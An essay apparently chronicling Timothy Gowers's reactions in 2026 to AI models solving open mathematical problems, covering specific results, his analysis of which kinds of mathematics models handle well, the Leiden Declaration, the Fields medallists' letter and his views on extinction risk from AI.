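Rajagopal assessed the work in a guest section of the post. He considered the first improvement a routine modification of his own argument, but the second depended on a new idea. His sets had included geometric series such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64. These are useful because few of their sums coincide, and those that do follow a simple pattern: 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0, and so on for each later pair of neighbours. However, the terms grow exponentially. Rajagopal asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether some other set could have similar sumset sizes while containing only numbers of polynomial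 size. He did not know whether this was possible.

ChatGPT started from a set of numbers u₁, …, uᵣ whose sums essentially never coincide, even with as many as h² terms. It then added 0 and the multiples 4u₁, …, 4uᵣ to the set. Each u gives one coincidence, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0, and there are few others among the sums that matter. The geometric series links every term to the next, but the new set links terms only in separate pairs, so it has about half as many coincidences as a series of the same length, which is enough. Known methods give u's of only polynomial size, which removes the exponential growth. Rajagopal described the result as "half a geometric series squeezed into a polynomial interval". He said he would have been very proud to come up with the idea after a week or two, and that as far as he could tell it was completely original.

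Once the new sets have replaced the geometric series, ChatGPT's argument is almost identical to Rajagopal's. Gowers said his own mathematical input was zero, but the model had Rajagopal's framework to work with, and Rajagopal had also identified the question that needed answering. The bound is very loose. Rajagopal calculated that numbers up to about k^(10h³) are enough, while the easy lower bound is about k^h. For threefold sums (h = 3), these are about k²⁷⁰ and k³.

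Gowers judged that the result would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis in combinatorics, though not an amazing one, because it relied so heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. A student would still have needed quite some time to digest the paper, learn its algebraic techniques and look for places to improve it. His assessment seems fair, and it is hard to reconcile with the plateau he had forecast eight months earlier. He had allowed then that models might find easy arguments that experts had missed, but here the leading expert on the problem had not known whether the construction existed. Gowers was less sure about other fields, where mathematicians often start from a set of related ideas rather than a question and need to recognize which observations are interesting.

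### A famous conjecture, and two problems of his own

A much bigger result came the same month. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. According to CMS Notes, Gowers said he would without hesitation recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. In a remark quoted in a comment on Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, he suggested that people had not found it because many of them may have believed the conjecture and so had not looked hard for a counterexample.

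Mathematicians outside OpenAI checked and simplified the construction. They also traced its ideas to earlier work by Jordan Ellenberg, Akshay Venkatesh and others, which the model had not credited. Within five weeks another AI system had formalized the whole proof in Lean, using more than a million lines of code. OpenAI's model had solved a famous problem largely with existing ideas, as Gowers had noticed models doing in smaller cases.

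By July this had happened to his own problems. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a post on a declaration about AI and mathematics, he reported that GPT 5.6 Pro had solved two problems that he very much liked and had thought about hard, each at the first attempt. Younger collaborators had given the problems to the model with his approval. He found the experience strange and "not particularly pleasant", though he was also quite pleased to see the problems solved. He compared the feeling to the one he gets when another mathematician solves a problem he is fond of.

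He had also just used Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, to formalize a complicated paper in Lean without needing to know any Lean. Models were making fewer things up, so he worried less about plausible but wrong proofs than he had the previous September.

In the same post, Gowers said he thought AI would at some point surpass people at every part of mathematics, including solving problems, and perhaps posing them, building theories and choosing definitions. Some people considered it obvious that this would happen within two to three years. Gowers said that it might, but that mathematicians could get lucky and go on doing interesting work with AI for quite a bit longer. This timescale is much shorter than the "small number of decades" he had given in 2017, and it covers a broader range of abilities. His prediction is hard to prove wrong because he set no latest date and gave no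 probabilities.

### The August analysis

In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, roughly a group that finite permutations cannot approximate. Another concerned Ramsey numbers. If every pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colours, a large enough collection of points must contain a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. For two colours, six points are enough. OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

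A few days later, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), he tried to work out what the successes had in common. Nearly all the most famous ones seemed to be counterexamples. These included the unit-distance result, the two August results and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found in July with the help of Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that polynomial maps meeting a certain condition on their derivatives never send two points to the same place. According to CMS Notes, Alpöge's map meets the condition but sends three points to the same place.

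A counterexample is surprisingly hard to define. The obvious definition, an object that shows a statement about all objects of some type to be false, is too broad. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point N is the sum of three primes. In purely logical terms, such an N is a counterexample to the statement that, however large a number is, some larger odd number is not the sum of three primes. Nobody describes his work as finding a counterexample, because the difficulty lay in proving something about every large odd number.

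Gowers compared this with a result from his old field, Banach spaces. A standard measure of how different two n-dimensional spaces are never exceeds n. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that, for some fixed positive c, every dimension n has two spaces that differ by at least cn. The statement has much the same logical form as Vinogradov's: some number exists such that, for every n, suitable objects exist. But here the difficulty was finding the spaces, which Gluskin did by choosing them at random, so his result is clearly an example.

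Whether an example counts as a counterexample also depends on what people believed beforehand, and Gowers saw both the sofic group result and the Ramsey result as examples more than counterexamples. He doubted that many experts had firmly believed that all groups were sofic. He had once worked on an equivalent form of the Ramsey problem, trying to prove what turned out to be true.

Almost all research involves finding something, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work or an intermediate property that links two others, so Gowers rejected the idea that models have a special talent for statements of the form "there exists". He also rejected the idea that models can find only counterexamples, since they had proved difficult general statements too. But at that point their best theorems had mostly been weaker than their best counterexamples.

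His own explanation was that models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to try many unpromising ideas until one succeeds. Some ways of finding an example suit this approach very well, such as running through the standard examples, choosing one at random or building one in stages to meet a list of easy conditions. Other ways require more judgement, such as leaving an object unspecified to see which properties the proof requires, trying to prove the opposite and studying what goes wrong, or repairing a failed guess.

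The weakness Gowers still saw in the models was a poor "nose", by which he meant the ability to sense which approaches are promising and drop the rest. When he discussed open problems with GPT 5.6 Pro, its suggestions often looked less promising once he had thought about them carefully. It also often reported reducing the problem to a narrower one, which stopped being encouraging after the fifth time without obvious progress. He thought models might not develop a nose easily because, as he had argued earlier, published proofs hide the dead ends. Models can also do so much searching that they have less need to avoid it. But he did not rule out that they would have a nose within a year or two.

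His evidence was mostly his own impressions and the reactions of experts, who were often amazed at first and then decided the approach was not very novel. He suggested testing the explanation on weaker models that had seen little of the mathematical literature. He also said he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose in a high-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, with no three in a line. The solution greatly improved on all earlier bounds with a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly put it to new uses.

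The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* objects that this test has no deadline, and that people will argue over whether the method was already in the training data. Gowers had raised the training data problem himself. The article also complains, fairly, that another outlet had presented him as a sceptic, when he expected rapid progress to continue.

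### What has happened since

AI systems continued to solve open problems through the autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of them as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Only 78 of the 372 (21%) were counterexamples. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

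This supports Gowers's view that models have no special talent for counterexamples. But the pattern he had set out to explain did not hold among the October results, and may have been a coincidence in a few early successes.

The evidence on his explanation is mixed. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before and suggests that the model did not rely on enormous searches. But OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so roughly nine in ten attempts produced nothing to release, as one would expect from a system that tries many things and sometimes succeeds by luck.

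Mathematicians' reactions are also mixed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both used a trick of Sauer's, on problems he considered as far apart as possible. The trick replaces a geometric object with one from another branch of mathematics. Using it this way takes more than a good memory, but it is still applying a known method to new problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson went further in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), crediting all 372 papers with clever new ideas that mathematicians could put to other uses once they understood them. The cap-set solution soon had that kind of effect, but two months is too short a time to tell whether any of the October papers will.

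On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities behind Lean and its library verified the proof. The result also counters the suspicion that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, because people had named this one in advance as a sign of very powerful AI.

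The proof seriously challenges the claim about a poor nose. Gowers had expected people to keep an advantage longest on problems where the search is deep and branches so heavily that even a computer must discard most options. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), the formal proof runs to 17 million lines. Blind search could not get anywhere near that depth. Some of the judgement may have been human, however. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting" by Alpöge, a mathematician. The model's explanation is also more than 250,000 pages long, very unlike the proofs Gowers had in mind, whose methods come to seem beautiful and natural with hindsight. A model could therefore pass his test for finding deep arguments without producing elegant ones.

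### The bitter lesson

These results removed much of the reason for Gowers's own project, which he had hoped would extend the range of problems that computers can solve. In July he wrote, "that ship has sailed now, and that saddens me". He still saw value in his group's work but said it had become "a tougher sell".

In September Gowers said more explicitly that language models could clearly prove interesting theorems without his group's insights, so the group had lost one of its main motivations. He said they had had to accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods using more computation end up beating methods built on human insight. The group had always known this might happen, but they were surprised by how quickly it did.

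In his August post, he suggested penalizing models during training for exploring too many dead ends, or for taking answers from the literature, to give them a better sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. This was a further concession, because if this worked, models would learn to search more as people do without anyone having to write down how people do it, as he had spent years trying to do.

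The remaining aim is to understand human mathematicians, which Gowers still considers a very interesting and valuable intellectual exercise, even if people can use language models as black boxes to get the proofs. He left his reasons for a future post.

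## 2026: what is left for human mathematicians

Papers like Nathanson's had been a good source of first research problems for students. A beginner who solved one had settled an officially open question, which was hugely encouraging. Since ChatGPT's success with Nathanson's questions in May 2026, supervisors have had to find problems that a model can't solve.

### Training and motive

Gowers concluded that training new PhD students, which had always been hard, had just become harder. Proving something new that at least one other person found interesting used to be enough to contribute to mathematics. Now the result also had to be one that a model could not prove. He softened this a little because students could use models too, so they needed only to achieve something with a model that it could not achieve alone.

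Somebody starting a PhD in autumn 2026 will finish in 2029 at the earliest, and Gowers guessed that by then research would have changed "out of all recognition". The change may come sooner. In October 2026, Etingof and Gerovitch argued in *Mathematics of the Future* that mathematicians could no longer work in the old way even if AI stopped improving that day.

People sometimes write to Gowers asking whether it still makes sense to go into research. He warns them not to do it for lasting fame, because the time when a theorem could carry someone's name forever may be nearly over. He asked readers to imagine a mathematician who solves a major problem in a long exchange with a model, giving useful guidance while the model does the technical work and has the main ideas. He did not think people would regard this as a major achievement by the mathematician. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that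 Alpöge obtained from Claude in November raises the same question about credit.

Gowers still saw a great deal of value in struggling with hard problems, though he did not think the pleasure of solving them was enough to justify several years of work. A better reason was that people who solve problems themselves learn how problem-solving works, which they would not learn from reading other people's solutions. He expected this to make them better at using AI, just as good programmers get more out of AI that writes code, and people who know arithmetic notice when a calculator's answer looks wrong. He also thought the skill would transfer to other kinds of work. But this argument works better as advice for the next few years than as a permanent reason to do mathematics, because it depends on people still having something to add. Proof assistants already catch many errors that mathematicians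 once had to notice themselves, and Gowers expects that AI will eventually need no human help.

### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 Gowers went to a workshop in Leiden, in the Netherlands, where mathematicians discussed AI with historians, philosophers and computer scientists. It led to the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, a statement of the values that mathematicians should protect, the threats to them from AI, and what individuals and institutions should do. More than 3,000 people had signed it by late July. Gowers had not, although he was glad that it existed and agreed with most of it. He thought it made confident assertions about matters on which he was uncertain, so he explained his own position in a blog post. These were his reactions to its five values:

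| Value in the declaration | Gowers's view |
|---|---|
| Proof gives certainty and understanding | Rigorous proof will matter even more with AI |
| Results have specific authors, who take credit and responsibility | Unsure that this is worth fighting for |
| Anyone can check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Agrees without reservation |
| Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards | Has doubts, since good judges can disagree without either being clearly wrong |
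| Mathematics produces a community with understanding and judgement, which shapes its own research | Holds this very strongly, but thinks directions emerge without experts setting them |

Gowers explained his doubts about ownership with a thought experiment. Suppose an AI system reads the literature, solves many of the problems it finds there, and formalizes its solutions, so nobody seriously doubts that they are correct. No person then has anything to take credit or responsibility for. The proofs might still be hard to follow, so suppose also that a language model can explain them very well, at whatever level of detail the reader wants. He asked whether mathematicians should resist such a future, and why.

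One reason is that it would take much of the fun out of the subject. Gowers said he would be sad to lose a way of life that had sustained him for forty years. But he was uneasy about rejecting an easier way of doing mathematics because a tiny fraction of people enjoy the slow way. Once the change had happened, people might be no more bothered by theorems without owners than they are by stars without names.

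Mathematics in autumn 2026 did not yet meet the conditions of his thought experiment. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, found some tremendous ideas in OpenAI's October papers, but he called them atrociously written, complained about their attribution and noted that some were wrong. This doesn't refute the thought experiment, which is about the future, but for now someone still has to explain the mathematics.

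Gowers also questioned several of the recommendations, including that credit should always belong to people. He pointed out that nobody had credited a human with solving the unit-distance problem. He thought this was right, even though the model had used difficult human mathematics and people had done a wonderful job of explaining its proof. He favoured crediting the earlier ideas that a model may have used, but expected this to matter less in the longer term as ownership broke down.

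The declaration also recommended that nobody use papers as training data without the author's consent. Gowers replied that nearly all papers now appear first on the preprint server arXiv, where anyone can read them, and that mathematicians are delighted when other people learn from their work. He accepted that someone might object to a machine learning from it, for fear of what the machine could then do. But he did not answer the declaration's complaint that some companies had exploited access arrangements never intended for AI, or had broken copyright law.

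He disagreed more firmly with the recommendation to insist on peer-reviewed publication. He has long disliked the journal system, and thinks journals now add little to a preprint except some prestige. If the number of AI-generated papers made the system unsustainable, he would count that as a benefit. In May he had proposed a separate repository for results produced by AI. It would accept a result only if a mathematician vouched for it or, better, a proof assistant had checked it, and perhaps only if it answered a question from a paper written by a person. These checks would deal with correctness, but refereeing also makes at least a few specialists read a paper closely, and Gowers would need some other way to encourage that.

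The declaration also warns that technology companies could take control of which questions mathematicians study. Gowers thought mathematicians had more power than this suggests. When a company produces a result, mathematicians tend to reply by pointing out something its system still can't do, and the company then feels challenged to do it. This gives mathematicians influence over what companies attempt, but it also encourages companies to target the problems mathematicians care about most.

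### The possible loss of a community

Gowers's main worry was that AI could destroy mathematical culture, because much of what mathematicians know exists only in their heads. He imagined a world without AI in which a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but nobody would know what to do with it, and reviving the subject would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if people no longer wanted to spend years reaching research level in mathematics. After a decade or two, the literature might be vastly larger but have no community of experts who collectively understood parts of it. Almost all of mathematics would then be like the areas that now survive only in old papers nobody reads.

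He thought mathematicians should try very hard to prevent this, partly by changing what they reward. If one person got a model to solve an important open problem at the first attempt, and another worked through the solution and explained it so that other mathematicians could learn from it, Gowers would give most of the credit to the second person. That credit would be less like admiration for talent and speed and more like gratitude to someone who has written a beautiful textbook. He suggested that research mathematicians might one day select from a vast amount of AI-generated mathematics and write books about what they had chosen.

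Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, made a similar proposal in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants mathematicians to give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally received. He added that outsiders who think mathematicians only produce proofs will assume that machines have made the profession obsolete. Gowers's group had already been collecting motivated proofs, but to train AI systems.

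Gowers acknowledged an objection to his own proposal, that AI might learn to do the explaining too. A future "ChatGPT 8.2" might ask about a reader's tastes and background and then write the ideal textbook for that person. He expected people to remain better at selecting and presenting mathematics for a little while, but saw no reason to assume that AI could never do it. If everyone had a different book, they would lose the pleasure of discussing mathematics with others who knew the same things. A model could restore this by deliberately teaching many people the same topics, but he noted that a model capable of such social engineering would raise its own safety issues.

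The objection is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make a career of explaining AI proofs. It is less serious if the aim is to keep a community alive, because people can understand mathematics together whether a person or a machine wrote their books. Etingof and Gerovitch, who also want to move away from what they call an "ownership culture", have ideas about hiring that suit this aim well. They would judge candidates more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. Candidates would have to show understanding in person, which is harder to hand over to a model than writing a paper.

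### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal published a joint letter about AI and mathematics. One of them, Tao (2026), explained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the letter came out of discussions over the previous week and that they had felt it was too urgent for wider consultation. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, noted that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, describes a surge of open letters after OpenAI announced its solution of the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern how fluids flow. By 18 September, more than 7,000 people had signed the medallists' letter, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI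 in Mathematics”* (2026).

The medallists argued that AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians use them to measure how well they understand a subject, because solving one has always been a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify those ideas until they are fit for a textbook, which can take many years. Solving problems is therefore "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and the medallists feared that producing answers ever faster could undermine that understanding. They also complained that companies rushed to announce results without proper write-ups or credit for earlier work.

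Gowers declined to sign this letter too, and gave his reasons six days later. He began with a story that supports the medallists. When he was about 11 he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that two positive nth powers never add up to another nth power if n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had not yet proved it, and he made a serious attempt. He started with cubes and looked at the gaps between consecutive ones, hoping to see why no gap was itself a cube. He then took the differences of the differences, and so on:

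- **Cubes:** 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- **Differences:** 7, 19, 37, 61
- **Second differences:** 12, 18, 24
- **Third differences:** 6, 6

The second differences go up in equal steps, and the third are all the same. He found by experimenting that taking repeated differences of nth powers always leads to a constant sequence, whose value is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This did not lead to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but when he later learned about difference sequences at school or university, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself.

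Gowers did not know that Leonhard Euler had dealt with the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. So people can still learn a lot from a problem that someone else has solved. But Gowers had been captivated by a problem that no one had solved, and AI may leave few of those to attract other 11-year-olds.

Gowers mainly disagreed with the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. In his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), he had described a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems because they lead to understanding. He thought mathematics had benefited from having people all along the spectrum, and he did not want to tell a large fraction of them, including himself, that their temperament was wrong.

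He also hoped nobody would dismiss his view because of his contacts at OpenAI, which he disclosed in the same post. He said his own research gave him more reason to oppose AI than to support it, because language models had overtaken that research. He agreed with the signatories that mathematics faced a crisis, and did not want to lead an opposing camp or see the community bitterly divided.

The medallists' letter already contained their best answer to Gowers. They wrote that ideas from AI would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject, and that without such people the "human transmission chain" would break. This argument is about what happens to an idea after someone has had it, while Gowers's spectrum describes what makes individuals want to do mathematics. Even someone who cares only about solving problems depends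 on other people having digested and taught earlier solutions. One can therefore respect every temperament on the spectrum and still think that solutions are arriving too fast for anyone to absorb. Gowers suspected that most signatories were chiefly concerned about collective understanding, and its loss had been his own main fear in July.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether people have to do this work. The medallists assumed that they do, while Gowers's thought experiment allows for a machine that explains everything well. The evidence so far favours the medallists, since human mathematicians simplified the unit-distance construction and traced its ideas to earlier work.

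Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, made a different criticism of the letter in a response published by Proofs and Prompts. He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding changes. For example, mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof runs to thousands of pages and no individual can fully absorb it. He expected that groups of mathematicians might have to interpret AI proofs together, and did not think this was necessarily bad. But his argument also depends on there being enough trained mathematicians to do this.

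### Gowers and Tao

Terence Tao signed both the Leiden Declaration and the medallists' letter. He and Gowers have long had different expectations of AI. Gowers has thought since 2000 that computers would eventually find proofs without human guidance. Tao was more interested in people and machines working together, as in his project to formalize the Freiman–Ruzsa proof. *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026) describes Tao as sceptical of OpenAI's o1 model in autumn 2024 but optimistic about a future shared by people and machines. By the summer of 2026 he was raising questions about that future. Events have since been closer to what Gowers expected, although people have often still chosen the problems and guided the models.

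They also differ on what mathematics is for. The letter Tao signed puts understanding first, while Gowers considers solving problems an equally legitimate aim. In practice they want to protect much the same things, including rigorous proof, credit for the ideas that models use, and a community that understands the results. Tao even used his own blog to publish Gowers's reasons for not signing. Their ties to the industry don't explain the disagreement either. Tao signed the letter, which criticizes AI companies, although he has collaborated with them, and Gowers, who did not sign, has never taken money from OpenAI.

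Ben Green, who worked with both men on the Freiman–Ruzsa proof, described the situation similarly at a Royal Society meeting on mathematics and AI. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* quotes him as seeing "potential for a golden age of mathematics", but also a threat to much of what mathematicians value.

### The pace of AI and the risk of extinction

In July Gowers wrote that he would have preferred AI to develop more slowly but saw no practical way to slow it down. He thought mathematicians should try to benefit as much as possible from the changes and limit the damage. He also explained that when he calls an AI result "remarkable", he means only that it surprised him very much. He said he had mixed feelings about such results.

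By October Gowers was thinking about a much greater danger, human extinction. Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026, had announced immediately afterwards that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. In September he announced that he was setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers agreed to join its scientific advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained that he was not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman. He joined because he didn't know how worried he should be, and with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about it.

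He also thought that mathematical training suited people to this work. If mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average, or 0.1% of the world's population. This is a reason the work might be worthwhile, but nobody knows whether mathematicians could reduce the risk by that much.

Gowers admitted that he had avoided the subject of AI risk for some time. He had worried more about climate change, and feared that learning about AI risk would give him moral responsibilities he did not want. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. It never appeared, and Gowers suspects this was mainly because his arguments were too basic. His main argument was that an AI system would have to want things before it could want to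 kill people, and that it was not clear AI systems want anything. The usual reply is that a system can be dangerous if it pursues a goal effectively, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

He now regards his earlier arguments as the first layer of a debate in which each argument has a well-known reply, and each reply has its own replies. He read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, within a day and found it better than he had expected, but he remained too uncertain to recommend a position. He wrote his post to persuade people who dismiss the risk using first-layer arguments that they need to answer the replies.

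Other mathematicians took a firmer line. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, reported that 42 mathematicians with no significant involvement with AI companies had written to the society's president, Sir Paul Nurse, to express extreme concern about the pace of AI. Tao supported the letter, but his work with the industry made him ineligible to sign it. Green argued that mathematicians are unusually well placed to answer the charge that the danger is only hype, because they can see how fast AI is improving. What they see is good evidence of AI's capabilities, but the ability to prove theorems is weak evidence of whether AI systems would harm people or whether anyone could stop them.

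Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term, than any theoretical work by mathematicians. Such a treaty would be the kind of practical way to slow AI down that Gowers could not see in July.
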